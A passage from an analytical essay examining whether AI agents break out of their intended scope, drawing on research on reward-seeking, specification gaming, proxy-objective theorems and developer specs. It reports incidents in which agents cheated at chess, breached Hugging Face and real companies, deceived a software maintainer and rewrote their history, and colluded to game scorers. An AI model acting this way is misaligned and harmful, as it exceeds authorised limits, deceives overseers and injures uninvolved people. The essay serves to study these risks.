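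### What training selects for

The argument from selection does not depend on these claims about rationality. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automatic process, scores what a model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common over many rounds. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) gives a formal version of the argument for agents that must sometimes choose between their task and another objective. Selection in a sandbox favours the agent that always takes the task action over agents that settle the conflict in any other way. This holds whatever objectives the builders gave the agent, because selection acts only on what it does.

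That result concerns behaviour in the sandbox, which two quite different systems could produce. The first has many habits that happen to score well, while the second works out what the grader will reward and does that. They behave alike in training, but P1 describes the second system much better, because that system has an aim it can pursue in new situations.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell whether a model is following its grader or its users. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. They took four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages) from one training run of OpenAI's model o3, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They then trained copies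 of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one version, the documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer the opposite style. The other version reversed these preferences. If a model writes in whichever style the grader is said to prefer in both versions, it is following the grader and not the users.

The prompt did not state the grader's preference, because a capable model might recognise this as a test. The documents also never showed an AI acting on the preferences, so the models had no examples to imitate. The tendency to side with the grader grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, on average over 14 coding evaluations. The rise was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. In conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and the company's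 leadership, the side the models favoured changed comparatively little.

Another experiment comes close to testing whether a model will break out of its intended scope. A supervisor makes the model promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, but the model can finish its coding task only by breaking that promise. The documents describe either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

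| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The model knew about the limit because it had just promised to respect it. Whether it crossed the limit depended heavily on what it believed would score well, and much more so in the late checkpoint. In one example that the researchers picked out, the model recalled in its written reasoning that the leadership forbade broken promises, predicted that the grader would fail an honest answer, called its plan "explicit deception" and went ahead. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed.

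The late checkpoint's 87% rate of broken promises was about the same before it had read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards task completion did not increase it. Learning that the grader rewards honesty greatly reduced it. For P1, the size of the difference between the two rates matters more than either rate alone, because it shows that the model chooses its action by what it expects the grader to reward.

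Evidence from inside a model supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found its model Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently when they are easy to cheat in. When researchers altered the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

Højmark and colleagues caution that the rise over training comes from a single run, that most of the tasks were short, and that the extra training may have changed the models in unintended ways. The result may also not generalise to other models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. It could be that only some kinds of training produce reward-seeking. The method could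 also have failed, since Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

### Why variety matters

If some training runs produce reward-seekers and others don't, the variety of training environments may be part of the reason. Suppose a model trains for 1,000 rounds, and a strategy becomes 1% more common in each round where it is useful. Suppose also that the general strategy of working out what the grader will reward starts out a thousand times rarer than any trick that works in only one environment. With one environment, the trick and the general strategy are both useful in every round, so the trick stays a thousand times more common. With 100 environments, each trick is useful in only ten rounds while the general strategy is useful in all 1,000, so the general strategy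 ends up about 19 times more common than any one trick.

Two pieces of theory from 2026 reach the same qualitative conclusion, though real training is far messier. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

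This matters for P1 because developers want agents that can handle many kinds of work, so they train them on many kinds of task. A careful engineer's habits may be enough for a sales report, but a system with one general aim needs fewer such habits.

Reward-seeking would score well across environments, but so would doing what the user intends, wherever graders reward the right things. OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on beneficial traits into a broader run of reinforcement learning. The model became more truthful and more open to correction, and did better on dozens of evaluations of behaviours such as deception and reward hacking. The improvement carried over to domains the training did not include. So varied environments may well favour general aims over narrow habits without favouring bad aims.

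Even a thorough reward-seeker would not necessarily break out. If it believes the grader penalises crossing a limit, it has a reason to respect that limit, which is consistent with the 9% figure. The danger comes when it expects that nobody is checking, or that the grader scores only the result.

### Long tasks and inconsistent errors

The strongest evidence against P1 concerns what models do when they fail. A maximiser with the wrong objective should go wrong in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far this is true by giving models the same task again and again, usually at least 30 times. They split the error into two parts:

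error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from each other. The researchers define the model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance. Incoherence is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, on repairing real software, and on questions about AI safety. In every setting, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions take longer, so this might only have reflected difficulty. To check, they split the answers to the same question at the median length. The longer answers were still more incoherent, though about as accurate as the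 shorter ones.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making these models larger reduced bias (consistent error) much faster than variance (inconsistent error), meaning that they learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

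Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They suggest this is partly because only a tiny fraction of possible systems act as optimisers of a fixed objective. That reasoning has the same weakness as the counting arguments for power-seeking, because training doesn't pick systems at random. Their stronger reason is that small errors accumulate over a long task unless something corrects them. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers. An agent acting in the world can rarely repeat an action many times and average the results, but it can often rerun its tests and fix what it broke, and developers have good reason to train it to do so.

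The measure also fits breakout less well than it first appears to. If a software task has one test, which a model passes in a fraction *p* of its attempts, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*) and the total error is 1 − *p*, so the incoherence is *p*. A model that never passes the test therefore has an incoherence of zero, whether it is pursuing another goal or just can't write the code. These experiments are also about agents that fail, while the breakout argument is mostly about agents that succeed at their objective. If an agent leaves its scope, finds someone else's solution and passes the test every time, its total error is zero.

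Incoherence counts against scenarios in which a system carries out a secret plan over months, since an agent that becomes incoherent after a few hundred steps is unlikely to manage that. Using a password without authorisation, however, takes only one step. An agent that did so in only one run in twenty would look inconsistent by this measure, but it would still have logged in to the company's systems without authorisation.

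Hägele and colleagues note that bias can arise when a model departs from its training objective or when that objective departs from what the designers wanted. They believe their tasks had little of the second kind, since a correct answer or a passed test was what everyone wanted. They worry that where designers specify the objective badly, this second kind of bias would come to dominate the error, because greater capability reduces the other sources of error but not this one.

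## Whether an objective can be written that keeps the system in scope

An agent that always does what serves its objective will still stay in scope if the objective includes the limits. P3 is the premise that the objective doesn't exclude out-of-scope actions, and the obvious way to make it false is to tell the system its limits and penalise it for crossing them. Proponents of the breakout argument reply that a penalty covers only the actions its designers managed to describe, and that a capable agent will find the ones they missed.

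### Adding a penalty

In the sales report example, a penalty of a thousand minutes for logging in to another machine would make the forty-minute rewrite the better choice. But suppose the cluster runs a nightly maintenance job that executes any script in the agent's folder. The agent can put the sales report in a script there, and the report will run on the cluster in three minutes without the agent logging in to anything.

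The staff can extend the penalty to cover this route, but there may be others. If they instead penalised any effect on other machines, the agent couldn't do its job, because it has to fetch the sales figures from a database on one of them.

The problem gets worse with more capable agents, because they can find more routes out of scope. Suppose the staff's description has a 99% chance of covering any given route. If the agent can find ten routes, the chance that the description covers them all is about 90% (0.99<sup>10</sup>). If it can find 500, the chance is below 1%. This assumes that the gaps are independent, which is too pessimistic if the staff can find a general phrase, such as "any use of the cluster", that covers many routes.

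A penalty also depends on what someone can measure. Thorstad cites an experiment that rewarded a system for having few unwatered tomatoes in view. The system learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. If the staff count logins from the cluster's records, the agent has a reason to delete those records. And if they penalise every login to the cluster without checking who made it, the agent has a reason to lock out the people who work there.

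Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that forbidding instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, only shifts the difficulty to defining those goals formally, which nobody knows how to do. The agent with the sales report, for example, acquires a resource every time it reserves memory. A useful ban would have to allow that while forbidding the agent to take over the cluster, and the staff were already struggling to describe that distinction.

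### How much a safe objective has to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) turn the worry about missed cases into a theorem. It applies to consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of the actions that produced them. An outcome is a full record of what happens, such as all the data and logs a coding agent will ever see. The designer's true reward gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1, but it is too complex to write down. The designer therefore gives the agent a proxy reward, fixed in advance. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

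One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages, then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. The grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. If the agent was allowed to adjust the thresholds, loosening them is reward hacking within its scope, but modifying the simulator would be breakout if the agent had any sign that this was off limits.

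An incompetent agent would be much safer, because an agent acting at random would probably never write a change that the company accepted. Marklund and colleagues use this contrast to define catastrophe in terms of two baselines. The first, the contemporary value, is the best average result from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. Their example is a robot with an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there. The second, the primordial value, is the best average result from skilfully optimising a reward function that contains no such information. A superintelligent robot doing this might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They set a safety threshold between the two baselines and call any performance below it catastrophic.

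This definition is broad enough that, if the threshold is close to the contemporary value, a "catastrophe" might be only slightly worse than having no AI. The intended cases are those where the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is far above it.

The theorem gives the least information about the true reward, in bits, that a proxy must contain for the agent to reach the threshold:

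information ≥ (1/*a*) × [*V* log₂(*V*/*b*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − *b*))]

Here *V* is the safety threshold, and *b* is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the results it is calculated from. The attainability, *a*, is the probability that a capable agent can produce a particular outcome on purpose, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula uses the attainability of the most attainable outcome.

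Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the baseline *b* is 0.01 and the attainability is one in a million. The expression in square brackets is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. Multiplying by a million gives about 2.3 million bits.

A simplified case shows where the multiplication comes from. Suppose all outcomes fall into a million groups and only one group will be possible, but the designer doesn't know which. One outcome in 100 is safe. The agent will produce the possible outcome with the highest proxy reward, so for an even chance of safety, the designer must give a safe outcome the highest proxy reward in about half the groups. Knowing which outcomes are safe in one group doesn't help identify the safe ones in the others, so the designer must supply 2.33 bits for each of the million groups. Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency plan that lists a safe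 alternative for every situation in which the earlier choices are impossible.

### When the requirement becomes prohibitive

2.3 million bits is a manageable amount of information, about 290 kilobytes, or roughly a short novel in plain text. If the designer supplied it through yes-or-no answers, each worth at most one bit, it would take at least 2.3 million answers, which a company with many users could collect.

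The requirement becomes impractically large if attainability is far lower or safe outcomes are far rarer. With an attainability of one in a trillion, the same calculation gives about 290 gigabytes. For the power-grid agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. Even at one terabyte each, a million outcomes would take a million terabytes, which is far more than any group of people could write.

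However, picking out a safe outcome can take far less information than describing one in full. If one outcome in 100 is safe, picking one out takes fewer than seven bits. It takes a terabyte only if just one outcome in 2 to the power of eight trillion is safe. Safe outcomes could be that rare if outcomes are complete logs, because almost every possible sequence of characters is gibberish. But this makes the designer's job harder only if the good logs can't be separated from the gibberish without going through them one by one.

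The theorem treats the rewards of different outcomes as independent, so learning that a year of normal operation is good would reveal nothing about the same year with one timestamp changed. Real preferences are not like this. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known clusters that each have a single reward, but the rewards of different clusters are still independent. They argue that the requirement could remain huge, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together, so a cluster may be no easier to attain than a single outcome.

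This is the weakest step in their case. A cluster such as "the power stayed on and nobody touched the safety equipment" contains an enormous number of logs, and a capable agent could produce at least one of them in almost any environment. If the cluster's attainability is 0.9, the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to 2.6 bits. Defenders can reply that such a broad cluster does not have a single reward, since the power might have stayed on because the agent took electricity from a neighbouring country. Excluding this would require splitting the cluster, then splitting it again for the next such case. The amount of information a safe objective needs therefore depends on how well a few general ideas can capture what people want, which the theorem doesn't establish.

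The theorem also assumes that what the designer wants is independent of what is attainable. This is doubtful for power grids, which people built so that the outcomes they want would be easy to reach.

Even so, the result explains why fixing faults one at a time can give false confidence. The grid company could forbid changes to the simulator as soon as it discovered the problem. Marklund and colleagues agree that a designer can usually patch any particular failure, and that no single bad outcome is inevitable, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance.

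### Optimising less hard

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. However little information a designer can supply, some proxy, optimised to a limited degree, will give better results than the contemporary value. This requires only that some of the equally good uninformed policies might turn out better than others. The method starts from a safe probability distribution over policies and penalises the agent for moving far from it. A policy's new probability is proportional to its old one times e<sup>λ*r*</sup>, where *r* is its expected proxy reward and λ is the strength of optimisation.

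Suppose an agent starts with 1,000 equally likely plans. It has 500 slow plans with a proxy reward of 0, 499 fast plans that stay in scope with a proxy reward of 1, and one breakout plan with a proxy reward of 2. The true values of these three kinds of plan are 0, 1 and −10, respectively.

| Strength of optimisation (λ) | Chance of a fast plan in scope | Chance of breakout | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
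| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.49 |
| 2 | 87% | 1.3% | 0.74 |
| 10 | 2% | 98% | −9.8 |

Moderate optimisation helps here because fast plans are common and the breakout plan is rare, whereas strong optimisation selects the breakout plan anyway. Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a language model close to an earlier version of itself during reinforcement learning and by stopping training early.

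The theorem shows that a good setting exists, but not how to find it. Maier and colleagues doubt that anyone can find it in advance. They draw on mathematical work on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose a plan's score is its true value plus an error. True values run from 0 to 10, and errors are usually below 1, but one plan in a million has an error of 1,000. Someone who compares ten plans will probably choose a good one, but someone who compares ten million will almost certainly choose one that scores highly because of its error. In this work, whether strong optimisation helps or harms depends mainly on whether extreme errors are more common than extreme true values.

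Maier and colleagues conclude that harm is a plausible default and that developers need a firm limit on optimisation. Their evidence supports the need for a limit better than it supports the claim about harm. They argue that nobody can measure how common extreme errors are, which is a good reason for caution but leaves the likely outcome unknown. An agent limited to behaviour close to the familiar will also find fewer new solutions, so companies that compete on results have a reason to raise λ until something goes wrong.

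Marklund and colleagues consider another remedy, updating the proxy while the agent works. The designer could correct the agent as it acts, and the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of. This resembles Russell's proposal for machines that keep learning what people want. The theorem assumes a fixed proxy, so it doesn't cover this approach. Marklund and colleagues also leave open what happens with systems that developers train and then freeze. Such systems don't explicitly optimise anything in use, although they might act as if they did. The theorem therefore depends on the strict reading of P1, the premise that the system acts as a rational maximiser.

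### Judging actions instead of outcomes

A designer can also score the agent's actions rather than their consequences. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives deontological, after the ethical theories that judge acts by rules. They give the example of training a system to imitate human actions, to which their theorem does not apply.

This removes some of the problems with penalties. If the staff forbid the agent to log in to the cluster, instead of penalising logins by anyone, it has no reason to lock other people out. A rule on actions can also list what is allowed and forbid the rest. Leaving an action off a list of forbidden ones may let the agent out of its scope, but leaving one off a list of permitted ones usually just makes it less useful. For example, if the staff forget to permit a harmless command, the agent will ask for it or do without.

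The weakness is that some permitted actions are very general. An agent that may write and run programs can do almost anything a computer can do. A rule against logging in would not block the script for the maintenance job, because the agent has to be able to write files in its own folder. Omohundro warned of a version of the same problem, that a machine might build other agents to do what it is forbidden to do. To close the gap, the rule has to cover actions that foreseeably lead to the cluster, but then it depends on predicting outcomes again.

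Rules on actions also limit what an AI can contribute. Marklund and colleagues point out that a designer can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to do it, whereas a system that only imitates people will struggle to do what nobody knows how to do. Designers can combine the two by letting an agent pursue an outcome only through permitted actions. This would probably work well for the sales report, since ordinary programming offers many ways to save time. The approach is less attractive when the most valuable solution is one that nobody thought to permit.

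### Understanding a limit and being moved by it

Thorstad's point about how much language models understand is also a reply to the problem with penalties. Engineers may get a goal badly wrong if they have to hard-code it, but we can't assume that a superintelligent system would need hard-coded goals. Thorstad cites the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argued in 2023 that language models' understanding of morality makes them much less prone to exploit badly stated goals.

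On this view, the staff can write "use only this server" without listing every route to the cluster, and the agent will understand that a script for the maintenance job breaks the instruction. Thorstad also expects broad training to make strange goals less likely, much as experience does in people.

This is a serious reply to both the theorem and the examples. A model trained on much of what people have written has probably learned far more than 2.3 million bits of information about what they want. A short instruction can then be enough, because it only has to point to something the model already represents.

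But a system can use what it understands to predict how people will react to an action, or to decide which action to choose. A con artist understands honesty well and uses that understanding to deceive people. The version of o3 that broke its promise in the experiment by Højmark and colleagues had understood the rule, so clearer wording would not have helped.

Maier and colleagues give a general reason why this can happen. They reject the common assumption that a trained model satisfies its training objective, because the model may be unable to represent the ideal behaviour, its training data are finite, and training stops before it reaches the best possible result. So a model may not learn even a perfectly worded limit. This is true, but it doesn't show that the difference will be large. A model could depart from its training objective in many small ways and still never use a stray password.

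The argument from understanding is stronger if developers put the understanding into the training objective. They can have a language model read what the agent did and judge whether the staff would have approved. Such a grader could recognise the script as a violation even if nobody had thought of it beforehand. But its judgements are still a proxy, and training may also reward the agent for actions that only look acceptable to the grader. How much this matters again depends on how strong the optimisation is. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, says that language models are good at doing what people mean and that training them to do so helps, but he doubts that it is enough in the end.

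So language understanding greatly weakens the claim that nobody can state the limits. It does much less to weaken the claim that a system may know the limits and cross them anyway, and P3 depends only on that second claim.

### How developers write limits down

Large developers now try to state limits in ordinary language, as two documents from the autumn of 2026 show. OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models must understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

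The updated Model Spec is founded on faithfulness to human intent, with a chain of command. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) says that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Under a chain of command, a user's choice cannot widen a limit set by someone higher up. In the penetration-testing study, however, a model treated a tester's menu choice as permission to attack a network outside the authorised scope. A new subsection of the Spec covers how a model should use conversations and other context to work out what people intend, which an agent failed to do when it took "continue" as permission to install software.

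The Spec combines judgement with rules. To minimise harm, for instance, a model should respect firm safety boundaries and consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions. This combination is sensible for preventing breakout because judgement can cover the script that no rule mentions, and a firm boundary is harder for a model to get around by deciding that the staff would not mind.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have answers that are right for several reasons at once, so a model doesn't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. For scope, the difficult case is a task that can be finished only by crossing a limit. If crossing the limit would also harm someone, the example doesn't show whether the limit alone should have been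 enough to stop the model.

Developers also have to train a model to adopt a written specification as its objective. OpenAI says that its current models do not fully live up to the new Spec and that it is exploring training methods to help them internalise it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September. Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, told Reuters it was a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The draft is 37 pages long and will guide development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). It bans certain actions outright. Microsoft has asked for feedback on the draft (Woollacott, *Microsoft's new code of conduct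 promises more control over AI development*, 2026).

The draft also requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). This rule covers the situation where the argument for breakout is strongest, when an agent has tried everything inside its scope and has nothing to lose by leaving it. An agent that ranks honest failure above success by breaking the rules will stop, even if it is certain that nobody would catch it.

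To train a model to have that ranking, Microsoft would need a grader that can tell the two kinds of success apart. Suppose the grader gives 1 point for a finished task, 0 for an honest failure and −9 for a workaround it detects. If it misses a fraction *m* of workarounds, a workaround earns *m* − 9(1 − *m*) points on average, which is more than an honest failure earns only when *m* is above 0.9. So with a heavy penalty, the model can learn the rule even if the grader catches only a fifth of the workarounds. But the grader will also wrongly flag some legitimate solutions. If it flags more than a tenth of them, they earn less than zero on average, and the model will learn to fail tasks it could have finished within the rules.

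## What happened when AI agents left their test environments

For a long time, the evidence about breakout came mostly from thought experiments, theorems and simple games. In 2025 and 2026, language-model agents crossed limits in several tests, and some entered the computer systems of real organisations.

### Cheating at chess

In early 2025, Palisade Research ran an experiment that resembles Omohundro's story of the chess robot. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports that the researchers told language models to win as black against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. The models entered their moves as computer commands, and they could also use commands to tamper with the game's files or get moves from Stockfish itself.

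The researchers ran hundreds of trials with each of seven models. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its trials and DeepSeek R1 in 11%, according to Schneier (2025), in *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules*. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of trials. The other five models made no attempt unless the researchers gave them hints. For example, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated more than two-thirds of the time when the prompt described Stockfish as "exceptionally strong" and "immune to confusion", according to *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, an article on Chess.com.

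That hint makes fair play look less likely to work, without permitting cheating. An agent whose objective is to win therefore has less to lose by cheating, as P2 (the premise that leaving the scope serves most objectives better) would lead us to expect. But a model might also have interpreted the hint to mean that the puzzle had a trick solution.

Nobody had told the models to leave the files alone, so the limit was intended but unstated. At least one model seems to have understood it anyway. In a losing position, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, but "not necessarily to win fairly", and then changed the position of the pieces. Unlike an ordinary chess program, o1-preview wasn't limited to legal moves, and in some trials it evidently treated illegal changes to the board as a way to win.

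Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, described the chess experiment as a toy setting and tested models in eight other settings. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. Every model they tested exploited its instructions in most of the settings. In four pairs of open models, compared before and after training that included reinforcement learning on reasoning, the rate of exploitation rose by 32% to 170%. Telling a model not to exploit a particular weakness, or letting it give up, reduced the rate substantially but not to zero. Much of this behavior was reward hacking rather than breakout, but these findings make it unlikely that the chess result was specific to chess.

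### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that test how well AI agents can attack software. In each task, an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of text that proves it got in. When OpenAI ran these tests in July 2026, it intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. The agents could install software through an internal service, which had some internet access.

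OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the trouble had started during training. In May, agents found that they could use this service to leave each other messages, and then to reach the internet. On 4 July their activity crashed the service. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which erased the messages, but the people leading the response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. The tests resumed, and by 8 July agents had found new ways to message each other and reach the internet.

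On 10 July an agent found working credentials exposed on the internet for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These were much like the stray password in the sales report example, but the agents also broke through barriers that nobody had knowingly left open. Over the next few days they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. By 19 July agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and a security alert that day finally led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, locked away the main model involved, and later paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release.

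The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents ran a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

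### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI first said the models had become "hyperfocused" on ExploitGym and gone to "extreme lengths" to obtain the test solution, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But METR found that the models were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

Within hours of making contact, the agents had discovered a shortcut for calculating the flag for any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the intended weakness. They therefore looked for ways to make the shortcut look legitimate, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. OpenAI's scorer only checked the flag, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting the answers they already had.

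METR sorted the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting credentials or infrastructure for shared use | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
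| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents' main motive was the scorer in about 60% of cases, and solutions or earlier attempts in about 30%. OpenAI still describes the search for solutions as a primary motive, and METR accepts that the two motives were often hard to separate. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass the test.

These numbers are approximate. METR had too little time to read most of the transcripts, so it used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but found errors, and said they couldn't rule out deception.

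There is better evidence that the agents knew they were out of scope. They had been told to use only the specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. Yet more than 90% of 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined in. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

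A few agents refused to take part, and one vetoed another agent's plan to email a real researcher because it saw the plan as social engineering. In the transcripts METR searched, between three and six agents considered telling a person what was happening, but none did.

This case meets the three tests for breakout better than any other here. The agents crossed a limit, their instructions stated that limit, and they crossed it to get a passing score.

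### Three incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own security test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. In each run, the model had to break into another machine on a simulated network and find a flag. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but the prompt put no limits on where it could look. The machines were actually connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the tests.

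| Model | What it did | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and used what it collected to enter a security company's infrastructure | Convinced itself that it was in a simulation and continued |
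| An internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't measure how often Claude would attack a real system if it came across one, because Claude may never have had the opportunity in many of the runs.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It found no model pursuing a goal of its own or deliberately trying to escape. That assessment seems fair for the research model, which stopped once it understood where it was, although Anthropic would have preferred it to stop sooner.

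The explanation is less convincing for Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, and never reconsidered. Like the agent that attacked the clinic in the invented example, it had reached a conclusion that let it carry on. It had ample warning if we judge it by the information it had rather than by its notes.

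Opus 4.7's behaviour is harder to excuse as a mistake, because it recognised in all four runs that the company was real. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. The prompt gave some grounds for this because it didn't specify which machines were off limits, but a prompt that describes a simulation doesn't authorise an attack on a real company.

Anthropic notes that the newest of the three models behaved best, but that three incidents under different conditions are not a controlled comparison.

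### Fake identities in the UK tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* confirms that agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of these runs, 19 in total. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

That is nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). However, the runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages inviting others to cooperate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

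In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when a bystander warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and rewrote its history to look harmless. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

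AISI emphasises that no agent escaped from a sandbox. It had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, and the limit they crossed was unstated because AISI hadn't thought it necessary to tell them to leave real people alone. The agent's attempts to cover up its activity suggest that it could predict the maintainer's objections, but AISI is still unsure when, or how far, it understood that the people were real. Some of its errors were plainly mistakes about identity. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent took two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because names and keywords happened to match.

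Agents have also exceeded their instructions outside laboratories. *AI Safety* (Lu and Bengio, 2026) describes an Australian who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked an agent running Claude whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system would let it cancel other people's places, and tested this by removing the first person on the list. The user told it to undo the change, but it couldn't.

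### Were the tests at fault?

Bad configuration explains how the agents in Anthropic's tests reached the internet. If the machines had been properly sealed, none of the three organisations would have been affected. Bad configuration explains the OpenAI incident less well, because the agents exploited flaws that nobody at the company knew about. It doesn't explain the UK tests, where AISI had deliberately opened the connection.

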